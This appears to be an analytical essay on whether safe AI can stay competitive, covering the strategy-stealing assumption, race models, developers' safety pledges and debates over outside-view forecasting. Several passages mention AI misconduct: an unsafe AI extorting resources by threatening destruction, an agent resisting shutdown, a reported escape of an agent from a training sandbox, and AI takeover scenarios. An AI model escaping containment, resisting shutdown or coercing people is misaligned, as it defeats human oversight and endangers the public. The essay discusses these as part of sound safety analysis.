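Christiano examined the premise of her argument and named it the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unsafe AI could use to shape the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable one that gains them about as much flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use. The people need an AI that is as good as the unsafe one at finding such strategies, so they don't have to watch the unsafe AI and copy its moves, which might be too late.

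Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he treats it as a good approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people might not know how to align powerful AI at all. Humans might also spend only a tenth of their resources on the long term while the unsafe AI spends everything, which would raise the AI's share of influence from 1% to about 9%. An unsafe AI might also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and people who want the world to survive can't credibly make the same threat.

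A majority doesn't have to match its rival's growth for long. With 99% of the resources and a growth gap of 30% a year, the safe side would stay ahead for about 15 years. Christiano notes that majorities can stop a minority, and the safe side could do so in that time. It is harder to explain how safe AI would get 99% of the resources, since most companies may already be using unsafe AI if it is cheaper from the start. A small faction also might not need to catch up if it could strike first in secret.

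Dai objected that following human wishes could itself prevent the AI from competing. He compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A player may see that the opponent is getting the better position but be unable to stop it without handing every decision to an AI that plays only to win. If the safe AI depends on its user for long-term planning, it will lose to an AI that does its own. If it plans beyond what the user can follow, it is less clear in what sense the user is in charge. Dai suspected that Christiano used a narrow idea of the user's preferences to argue that the AI was safe, and a much broader one to argue that it was competitive.

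Christiano replied that the AI would follow the preferences people would have after reflection, which include gaining useful resources and keeping control of them. If the user would expect a rival's resources to be more valuable, the AI should pursue those instead. This answers the worry about narrow instructions, but it makes the AI's safety depend on how well it predicts those preferences. Dai's objection remains serious until someone shows how to build and check such an AI.

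### Which kinds of safety competition erodes

Competition also gives companies a reason to make their products safer. An AI agent that deletes its customers' files will lose customers, so its developer has to fix it. Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, therefore suggests defining the safety at risk as the safety that does not help performance. If an agent serves its customers well but might one day resist being shut down, its developer loses no sales, so competition gives the developer no reason to fix the agent.

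A critic replied that competition makes safety worse only when the harm falls on outsiders. Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders can make matters much worse, but argued that people may also accept more risk to themselves to keep up. He describes competitive pressure as the slope of the curve that relates a competitor's effort to its chance of winning. The curve is flat when luck decides the outcome or when one side is too far ahead for effort to matter, and it can be steep when the two sides are close.

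In a simple model, two laboratories each divide their effort between speed and safety. The odds that the first beats the second are the ratio of their efforts on speed, raised to a power r, which sets the slope. As r rises, luck matters less and a small lead matters more. If one laboratory puts 10% less effort into speed than the other, it wins 47% of the time when r is 1, 26% when r is 10, and less than 1% when r is 50.

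Now let 1 − x also be the chance that the winner's AI is safe, and suppose that each laboratory cares only about winning with a safe AI. When the two are equal, a little more speed raises a laboratory's chance of winning at a rate of r/(4x), while its chance of being safe falls at a rate of 1. Neither wants to change its choice when

$$\frac{r}{4x}(1-x)=\frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad 1-x=\frac{2}{r+2}.$$

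In this model, r measures how much a small advantage improves a competitor's chance of winning. The two competitors each put 67% of their effort into safety when r is 1, but only 17% when r is 10. Each still wins half the time, so they gain nothing by sacrificing safety. If each valued a safe victory by its rival 90% as much as its own, both would put 67% of their effort into safety even when r is 10.

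In the best-known formal model of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the teams also differ in skill. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when skill matters less than taking risks. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when the teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. These models assume that safety and speed compete for the same effort, so they can't show how large the alignment tax is.

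### What developers have done under pressure

Developers have prepared for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly disclosed the change and the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

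Leading AI developers have also accepted some losses. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that the company has several times given up revenue or large parts of its lead. He also describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, and says those companies then became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that Anthropic also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second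 place. Neither company has said how large its losses were, so the cases show only that a leading developer can tolerate some delay.

Competition makes it harder for outsiders to check such claims. METR, which evaluates AI systems, based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) largely on evidence that the public can't see. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did publish sensitive figures about his company's progress. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

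The figures were for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers use it to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They did not want to end competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

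Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. A limit on the first stage would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

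Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with equal perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A company that obeyed it while a rival did not might fall behind by up to half a year's progress every year, far more than the two-month delay in the earlier example.

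A limit on pre-training perplexity could fail even if every company signed it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, and so appear to comply. Auditors would notice this trick but perhaps not a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, and whoever then broke the agreement could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would gain time, though they would prefer to limit the discovery of new methods too.

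Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and to leave states free to go further. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions without losing its lead. Whether that is true depends on the size of the lead. A country that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be first, but it can't do so every year unless it keeps rebuilding its lead.

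## Is the structural argument an outside view at all?

Much of the outside view's good reputation comes from studies of everyday planning. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes one in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished, on average, one day before it. When researchers asked how early they had finished similar work in the past, the average answer was also one day. The students would have forecast better by using their past record instead of their plans.

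Calling the structural argument an outside view gives it some of this reputation, but whether it deserves any depends on what kind of argument it is.

### What people mean by "outside view"

The psychologists who introduced the term meant a forecast from the statistics of similar past cases. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo argues that people now use it for many other things, which he listed from memory of hundreds of conversations. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. For safe AI, at least five different kinds of reasoning could go by the name:

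| What the speaker does | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Counts past cases | "Of 40 products that had to meet a new safety rule, 30 kept their customers." |
| Extends a trend | "The cost of safety has halved every year, so it will soon be negligible." |
| Cites a general causal model | "An extra requirement never improves the best design and usually makes it worse." |
| Appeals to opinion | "Most AI researchers expect safety to be expensive." |
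| Distrusts what sounds strange | "Safe superintelligence at no extra cost is too good to be true." |

Any of these can be reasonable, but the essay study supports only the first. Kokotajlo objects that the others gain credibility by sharing its name. For example, someone who suspects that AI researchers are too optimistic might shift a forecast towards pessimism and call this the outside view. But the size of the shift is a guess, and the forecaster may have ignored biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the specific method instead.

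One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay thought this went too far, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism" without making them useless. Another kept the terms because they seemed to mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Neither meaning makes the structural argument a count of past cases. Kokotajlo found people using "inside view" for having any model at all, and he listed one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive under both "inside view" and "outside view."

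### A causal model without numbers

The theorem behind the structural argument is true by logic, so proving it doesn't require past cases. But a forecast that safe AI will lose also depends on quantities that people could estimate from past cases, such as how much safety reduces competitiveness. People who make the argument usually don't estimate these quantities, so the argument is a general causal model with unmeasured parameters.

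Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses the term "weak inside view" for causal reasoning that gives a direction but no quantity. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he considers Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend, so he expected progress to speed up if minds running a million times faster replaced them, but he would not say by how much. The claim that safety will make AI less competitive also gives a direction but no quantity.

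A commenter objected that nobody can refute a prediction without a date, because its author can always say that the event hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem but said he couldn't produce numbers he didn't have. The structural argument has the same weakness. If safe AI sold well for ten years, a pessimist could still say that its disadvantage would appear later.

Wei Dai used both kinds of reasoning in a 2013 discussion, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. He first appealed to the record of philosophy, arguing that philosophers have fully solved almost no significant problems, so a team that must solve philosophical problems to build safe AI should doubt its own solutions. Later he argued that AI advances in spurts as new designs appear, and that much of the safety work for a design can't begin until the design exists. Careful developers would fall behind each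 time because others would not wait. Dai presented this second argument as his model of AI development and asked what was wrong with it. It resembles the structural argument and, unlike his argument about philosophy, does not rest on a record.

The structural argument could become an outside view if someone collected cases in which one competitor had to meet an extra requirement and another did not. If the competitor with the extra requirement lost in 70% of them, that figure would be the forecast, and the structural argument would help explain it. Until someone does this, research on the accuracy of reference-class forecasts supports the structural argument no more than it supports the specialists' case.

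### The advantage of fewer steps

A pessimist who stops calling the structural argument an outside view can still reasonably reply that a general model may be more reliable than a detailed one because it has fewer steps to get wrong. The economist Robin Hanson warns in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) that people forget "how quickly errors accumulate when reasoning about details". Suppose a safety method works only if ten independent assumptions are all true, and each has a 90% chance of being true. The method then has a 35% chance of working, while an argument that needs only two such assumptions has an 81% chance of being right.

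This is a good reason to believe that safety will require giving something up. To conclude that safe AI will lose, we need more steps, including the six premises we must add to the theorem. If the premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 53%. At 80% each, it is 26%.

Specialists also don't need every method to work. If three independent methods each had a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 72%, although a flaw shared by all three would make it much lower. In the 2013 discussion, a commenter similarly argued to Dai that there are usually many ways to do something, so it is unlikely that all of them require the same impossible step. Dai answered that they need not share an obstacle, because each approach to safe AI involves hard philosophical problems of its own. If he is right, adding methods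 raises the chance of success much less than in the calculation above.

General reasoning can also fail because of what it leaves out. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says that the reliability of abstract reasoning varies with context in complicated ways, except in mathematics, where dropping details causes few problems. This exception covers the theorem about the best designs, but not the step from the theorem to companies competing over AI.

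### The reference class problem

Counting cases requires deciding which cases to count. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be correct, but they support opposite conclusions about whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. If such men make up less than a tenth of each group, both statistics could hold whether Madeira helps all of them or none of them.

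In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the Englishman, that would ideally be other Englishmen with tuberculosis. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. If one of four similar patients recovered, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. For AI more capable than people, the narrowest relevant class is empty, because there have been no contests between safe and unsafe versions of it. Any wider class includes cases that differ from AI in ways that might matter.

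Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that some version of this difficulty affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, not just those that define probability as a frequency. He proposes treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. On this view, safe AI has one chance of success given that it is a regulated product and another given that it is an ambitious research project, and neither is its unconditional chance of success. Hájek concedes that people must still decide which of these probabilities to act on.

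According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. A hospital that predicts the recovery of 100,000 patients can check its forecasts separately for smokers, the elderly and many overlapping groups, and correct them where they are off. Nobody can do this for a competition over advanced AI that may happen only once.

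### When do past cases apply?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, when they debated on a shared blog whether a small AI project could improve its own system so fast that it took over the world. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson compared such an event with perhaps four past jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that another jump might be due within a century and might shorten the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. He also thought the advantage of going first had shrunk with each jump. Britain started the industrial revolution, for example, but gained little compared with the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected the next jump to cause only moderate inequality, and did not expect a small project's AI to take over the world.

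Hanson added that people would make excuses for treating the next jump as an exception. Yudkowsky thought this discouraged discussion of mechanisms, which the subject needed. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he explained that forecasts from students' records work because each new essay resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble one another, and because similar causes operate in all of them. Farming and self-improving AI do not meet these conditions.

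Yudkowsky called this argument over comparisons "reference class tennis". Hanson had compared advanced AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky could reply by comparing it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest a far more drastic change. Another writer had classed the idea with beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had allegedly come true. Whatever happened, one of them could say afterwards that it fit his reference class.

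Yudkowsky also argues that choosing a reference class requires an inside view. People might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed others, or because they know what it does to nerves and muscles. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he says that even the first kind of reasoning needs a prior judgement about which similarities matter. Calling brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" comes close to assuming the conclusion.

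Hanson replied that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was not trying to stop the conversation. He described outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He cared most about how well grounded the concepts were. His own came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

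In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he called the past jumps a "useful if weak" starting point and denied that they revealed a hidden law. He argued that dozens of influences on growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had suddenly and permanently become much faster only three times. Another influence, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, was therefore unlikely to cause another such jump without some reason to think it was unusually powerful.

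Yudkowsky's side has the stronger argument about confidence, because three or four events spread over hundreds of millions of years can't support a forecast the way hundreds of student essays can. But Hanson is right that avoiding reference classes doesn't remove the problem, because a causal model also depends on concepts that may fit badly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* suggests using an old pattern only if a rough causal analysis indicates that it should continue. That seems sensible for safe AI too, although optimists and pessimists will often disagree about whether a pattern should continue.

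People who use the structural argument can't end a discussion by calling it an outside view, since it lacks even a short list of cases like Hanson's. If they defend it as a causal model, Hanson's demand applies to them, and they need evidence that "constraint" and "competition" work in AI as they do in the settings economists have studied.

### Classes to which safe AI could belong

Safe, competitive AI could arguably be placed in any of several classes. The third column of the table gives a first impression of what a count would show.

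| Class | What to count | Which way it leans | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules in industry | The cost that new rules added to products | Optimistic | Rules usually apply to competitors too |
| Secure software | Wins and losses against less secure rivals | Pessimistic | Buyers may not be able to judge security |
| Ambitious technical research programmes | Programmes that reached their goal on time | Pessimistic | Unsafe AI is also an ambitious programme |
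| Predictions that regulation would ruin an industry | Predictions that came true | Optimistic | Some forecasters had a motive to exaggerate |
| AI methods that limited the learner | Methods that less restricted ones overtook | Pessimistic | Most of the limits had nothing to do with safety |

Picking one class can therefore determine the answer before anyone looks at a safety method. Averaging the classes doesn't solve this problem, because they count different things. A 5% rise in the price of a product and a 60% chance that a research programme finishes late have no meaningful average. The class of failed predictions contains arguments rather than technologies, and it is relevant because the structural argument resembles those that industries have made against regulation.

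The record can also be lopsided. When Dai cited the poor record of philosophy in the 2013 discussion, one reply was that people stop calling a problem philosophical once someone has solved it, so only the unsolved problems are still counted. The record on safety could be skewed in the same way, because a precaution that has no drawbacks soon becomes ordinary good design and people stop thinking of it as a constraint. The record of industrial rules may be skewed in the opposite direction, because governments are reluctant to pass rules that would destroy an important industry.

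Specialists can also exclude themselves from a discouraging reference class. Yudkowsky rejected the record of philosophers as a guide to his own prospects because their ways of thinking seemed completely unlike his. Dai asked who would belong to Yudkowsky's class besides the one author he had named. It is useful to ask this of any specialist who rejects a comparison, preferably before anyone knows how the proposed cases turned out. A specialist who can't name any similar past researchers may be right about being exceptional, but has no record to offer as evidence.

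### Would safety repeat the "bitter lesson"?

The last class in the table includes a famous case of a general argument that beat the specialists. In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first but held the systems back later. Methods that relied on search and learning eventually overtook those systems because they could use ever cheaper computing power.

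Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, many specialists worked on programs that would use a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions. Someone who knew little about chess but expected computing power to keep getting cheaper could have made a better forecast than those specialists.

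This is encouraging for people who prefer general arguments to detailed ones. But Sutton had a record from several fields and a measured trend in the price of computing, and the structural argument has neither. His record wasn't a complete count either, since he chose the examples, and some built-in knowledge survived. For example, the designers of many successful image-recognition networks built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, rather than leaving the networks to learn it.

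Whether the lesson extends to safety depends on how developers make an AI safe. Hand-coded chess knowledge determined how the program played, so it got in the way when a machine could find better moves by itself. A safety requirement can instead limit which results are acceptable and let the machine find the best way to achieve them. Both sides in Sutton's examples also had the same goal, such as winning at chess. Hand-coded knowledge lost because it was a poor means to that goal, so its defeat doesn't show how much performance is lost by adding a second goal.

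Some safety methods do look like the approaches that lost. Rules that people write for every dangerous situation won't improve when computing power gets cheaper. Restricting an AI to reasoning steps that a person can follow has the same problem, since a less restricted system may discover better steps that nobody understands. Other methods use learning to make the AI safe, for example by training it on people's judgements of its behaviour. Christiano's plan to adapt safety to whatever technique makes AI powerful is an attempt to base safety on the kind of method that wins in Sutton's lesson.

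Even those methods may depend on human checking, which doesn't get cheaper when computing power does. If AI can reliably do most of the checking, as Christiano hoped, safety could improve along with computing power. If people still have to check a fixed share of the work, their time becomes the bottleneck, and a rival who skips the checks gains a larger advantage every year.

In Sutton's examples, hand-coded knowledge often looked best at first and lost only when computers became much faster. If a safety method depends on human effort in a similar way, a low alignment tax in today's systems would be weak evidence that the tax will stay low.

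## How well do reference classes forecast, compared with detailed models?

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year he asked each member of the team to write down how much longer the work would take. All the estimates were between 18 and 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team as slightly below average, although his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later, after the ministry had lost interest.

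Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to introduce the terms inside view and outside view. They argued that someone who takes the inside view imagines how the plan will unfold, but a long project can go wrong in more ways than anyone can imagine. If a project faces twenty independent possible setbacks, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64%. The outside view allows for such setbacks without anyone naming them, because they delayed the earlier projects too. Kahneman and Lovallo concluded that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when both views are applied with equal skill.

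Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested the idea on students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In one study, 37 students who were finishing a thesis predicted that they would need 34 days on average, but they took 55. Even their estimates of how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days. When other students thought aloud while predicting, only about 7% of their thoughts concerned their own past experience.

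In a further experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would complete a short computer assignment. About 29% of the students who simply made a prediction finished by the date they gave. The researchers reminded a second group how early or late they had finished past assignments, and 38% of that group finished on time. A third group also had to explain how this record applied to the new assignment, and 60% finished on time. Knowing the base rate therefore helped little until students connected it to the new assignment. They tended to blame past delays on one-off events, so the record seemed irrelevant to them.

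Observers who predicted when other students would finish relied more on the past, but they made the opposite error and overestimated how long the work would take. Outsiders may therefore need to correct for their own pessimism as well as the optimism of specialists.

### Budgets for roads and railways

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. Planners first collect past projects that resemble the new one, with enough cases for useful statistics. They then calculate the percentage by which each exceeded its budget, decide how much risk of an overrun they will accept, and add the matching percentage to their own estimate. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI compiled such figures for the British transport ministry. According to their figures for railways, based on 46 projects, a line estimated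 at £100 million needed a budget of £140 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £157 million to reduce the risk of an overrun to 20%.

This method still starts with the planners' detailed estimate, then uses the reference class to correct for the error that such estimates usually contain.

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compares 107 major projects and finds that the average cost overrun in Britain fell from 38% to 5% after the country introduced reference class forecasting. Britain also exceeded its target for the probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while the United States, where the method has not caught on, fell short by 17%.

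But a before-and-after comparison can't show what caused the fall. Project managers may have improved in the same years, or ministers may have approved easier projects. The American comparison makes a worldwide cause, such as cheaper steel, less likely, but it doesn't exclude a British one. Larger budgets alone could also explain the fall. If Britain had raised every old budget by 31%, the average overrun would have dropped from 38% to 5% even if the projects cost the same.

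That would still be useful to a treasury that wants to know its bills in advance, because it would correct the average error. But it wouldn't help anyone tell which projects would go badly. A base rate for safe AI would have the same limitation. It might correct the usual optimism of people who propose safety methods, but it couldn't identify the one method that deserves it.

*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) follows a project in which reference class forecasting failed. In 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the signals on the country's railways, a budget the railway agency had set using the method. For some years the work went to plan. After the agency admitted in late 2015 that the project was harder than expected, its new managers announced that they would spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least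 nine years late and reduce the project's ambitions. Themsen concludes that the method doesn't make estimates more accurate, because the people and organizations that produce an estimate bring their biases to it whatever procedure they follow.

One failure is weak evidence against a method that gives only a probability. If a budget carries a 20% risk of an overrun, one project in five should exceed it. Themsen's explanation deserves more attention than his general conclusion. Somebody has to choose the reference class and supply the estimate to which the percentage is applied, and a planner who wants approval can lower that estimate beforehand. The Danish planners also had few close precedents, because few countries had ever replaced all their signals at once.

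### Forecasting tournaments

A randomized experiment can separate the effect of a method from other changes. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams forecast world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which had thousands of volunteers. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

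The project gave some of its volunteers, chosen at random, less than an hour of training in how to reason about probability. They learned to look for comparison classes (another name for reference classes), use base rates, average several estimates, revise forecasts when new evidence came in and watch for common biases. The project scored everyone by the squared distance between their probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. A 10% improvement is like going from 80% forecasts that come true 80% of the time to 83% forecasts that come true 83% of the time.

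We can't attribute all of this benefit to comparison classes, because the volunteers learned them together with the rest of the training. In the first year, part of the benefit also came from effort, since trained forecasters revised their forecasts on each question more often.

Another group in the first year learned to think in scenarios. They questioned their assumptions, identified the main causes and imagined the best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, about as much as the probability group's. This matters for the dispute over safe AI because scenario training is close to a disciplined inside view. Perhaps untrained forecasters did worse because they used details carelessly, and careful causal analysis would have helped them as much as a base rate.

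The best evidence for comparison classes specifically comes from the fourth year, when trained volunteers could tick which of ten principles they had used for a forecast. Only comparison classes were associated with significantly better accuracy. Two principles were associated with worse accuracy, including the post-mortem, in which a forecaster reviews what went wrong. Post-mortems probably don't cause bad forecasts, since people mostly hold them after a forecast has failed. Comparison classes may not have caused the better accuracy either, because able forecasters may use them more and also do better for other reasons.

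People's accounts of their own methods are unreliable too. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues therefore trained a program to estimate from forecasters' written reasons whether they had used a comparison class. In one example, about North Korean missile tests, a forecaster who wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths when he feels ignored was taking the inside view, while one who looked up the date of the last launch was taking the outside view. The program's results agreed only loosely with the boxes forecasters had ticked.

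In a 2019 tournament with 485 forecasters, the use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project's data the correlation was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the forecasters' writing that Karvetski and colleagues measured, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 10% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. How much forecasters grappled with conflicting considerations predicted accuracy about as well, with correlations of 0.20 in the tournament and 0.28 in the Good Judgment Project's data. So the evidence supports using comparison classes, but not relying on a single one and ignoring all the evidence against it.

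Tetlock had earlier run a smaller tournament for experts, from 1987 to 2003. According to a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, none of the experts did as well as simple rules that extended the current trend, and formal models did better still. Tetlock advises forecasters to start with the outside view and then adjust for what is special about the case.

### When comparison classes do well

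The tournament's questions were mostly about events a month to a year away. AI Impacts notes that world politics seems somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, but much less so at five, ten or twenty, and that the results are not direct evidence about forecasts of advanced AI. It still recommends using the outside view far more than people naturally would, because the skills that worked in the tournament seem general. Forecasters who did well on one kind of political question also tended to do well on others.

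A reference class is most useful when it contains many cases, its record includes the failures, and the causes of past results still apply. Quick feedback also helps, because forecasters can drop a class that proves misleading. Student assignments meet all these conditions. Railway projects meet most of them, but a planner may wait ten years to learn the final cost. The choice between plausible classes, discussed in the previous section, matters less when they all lead to similar forecasts.

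A detailed model can forecast better than a reference class when people understand the mechanism, can measure the present situation and have tested the model many times. For example, simulations of the atmosphere predict rain in London in May better than the historical base rate does for at least the next several days. About two weeks ahead, they are hardly better than the base rate, because small errors in the starting measurements have grown too large. The better method can therefore depend on how far ahead the forecast is, even for the same kind of event.

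Forecasts about safe AI vary in the same way. A company that wants to know how much a familiar safety method will slow down its next model can look at its last few models, and it will soon learn whether it was right. There is no precedent for decades of competition between safe and unsafe AI, forecasts of how safe AI will fare get no early feedback, and people disagree about the mechanism. None of these studies shows that base rates or detailed models work for a question like that.

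### Did base rates underestimate AI progress?

Each year, the Good Judgment Project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters". About 70% kept this status the following year, so they weren't just lucky. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other fields for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants made forecasts about dangers to humanity and nearer-term events.

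By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that superforecasters and specialists had given to the progress that AI actually made:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
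| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than this, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four rows aren't independent tests, since the same improvements in language models helped with all four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. These rules had an advantage, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast of all the participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending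 the trend either.

The tournament compared groups of people, not methods, so it doesn't show that base rates caused the superforecasters' larger error. Good forecasters do use base rates a lot, but the superforecasters also knew less about AI than the specialists did, and that alone could explain the gap.

Forecasts over a single year were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 2% before the survey opened and rose to 24% when a new model came out during the survey. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters had not extended the existing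 trend.

Past growth was a poor guide to AI companies' revenue in 2025. The median forecaster expected the annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew almost fivefold. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, though tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

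In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. This came very early in the forecast period, though it doesn't refute the forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

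Todd is on the panel and includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older, slower one. This was a sensible use of the record, but the faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low.

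Todd judges that leaders of AI companies did better than most forecasters, although they have an obvious motive to exaggerate. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd also thinks well of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, and reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it predicted. This is a success for a detailed model, but people pay attention to *AI 2027* partly because it has held up. Estimating the success rate of detailed scenarios requires counting the forgotten ones too.

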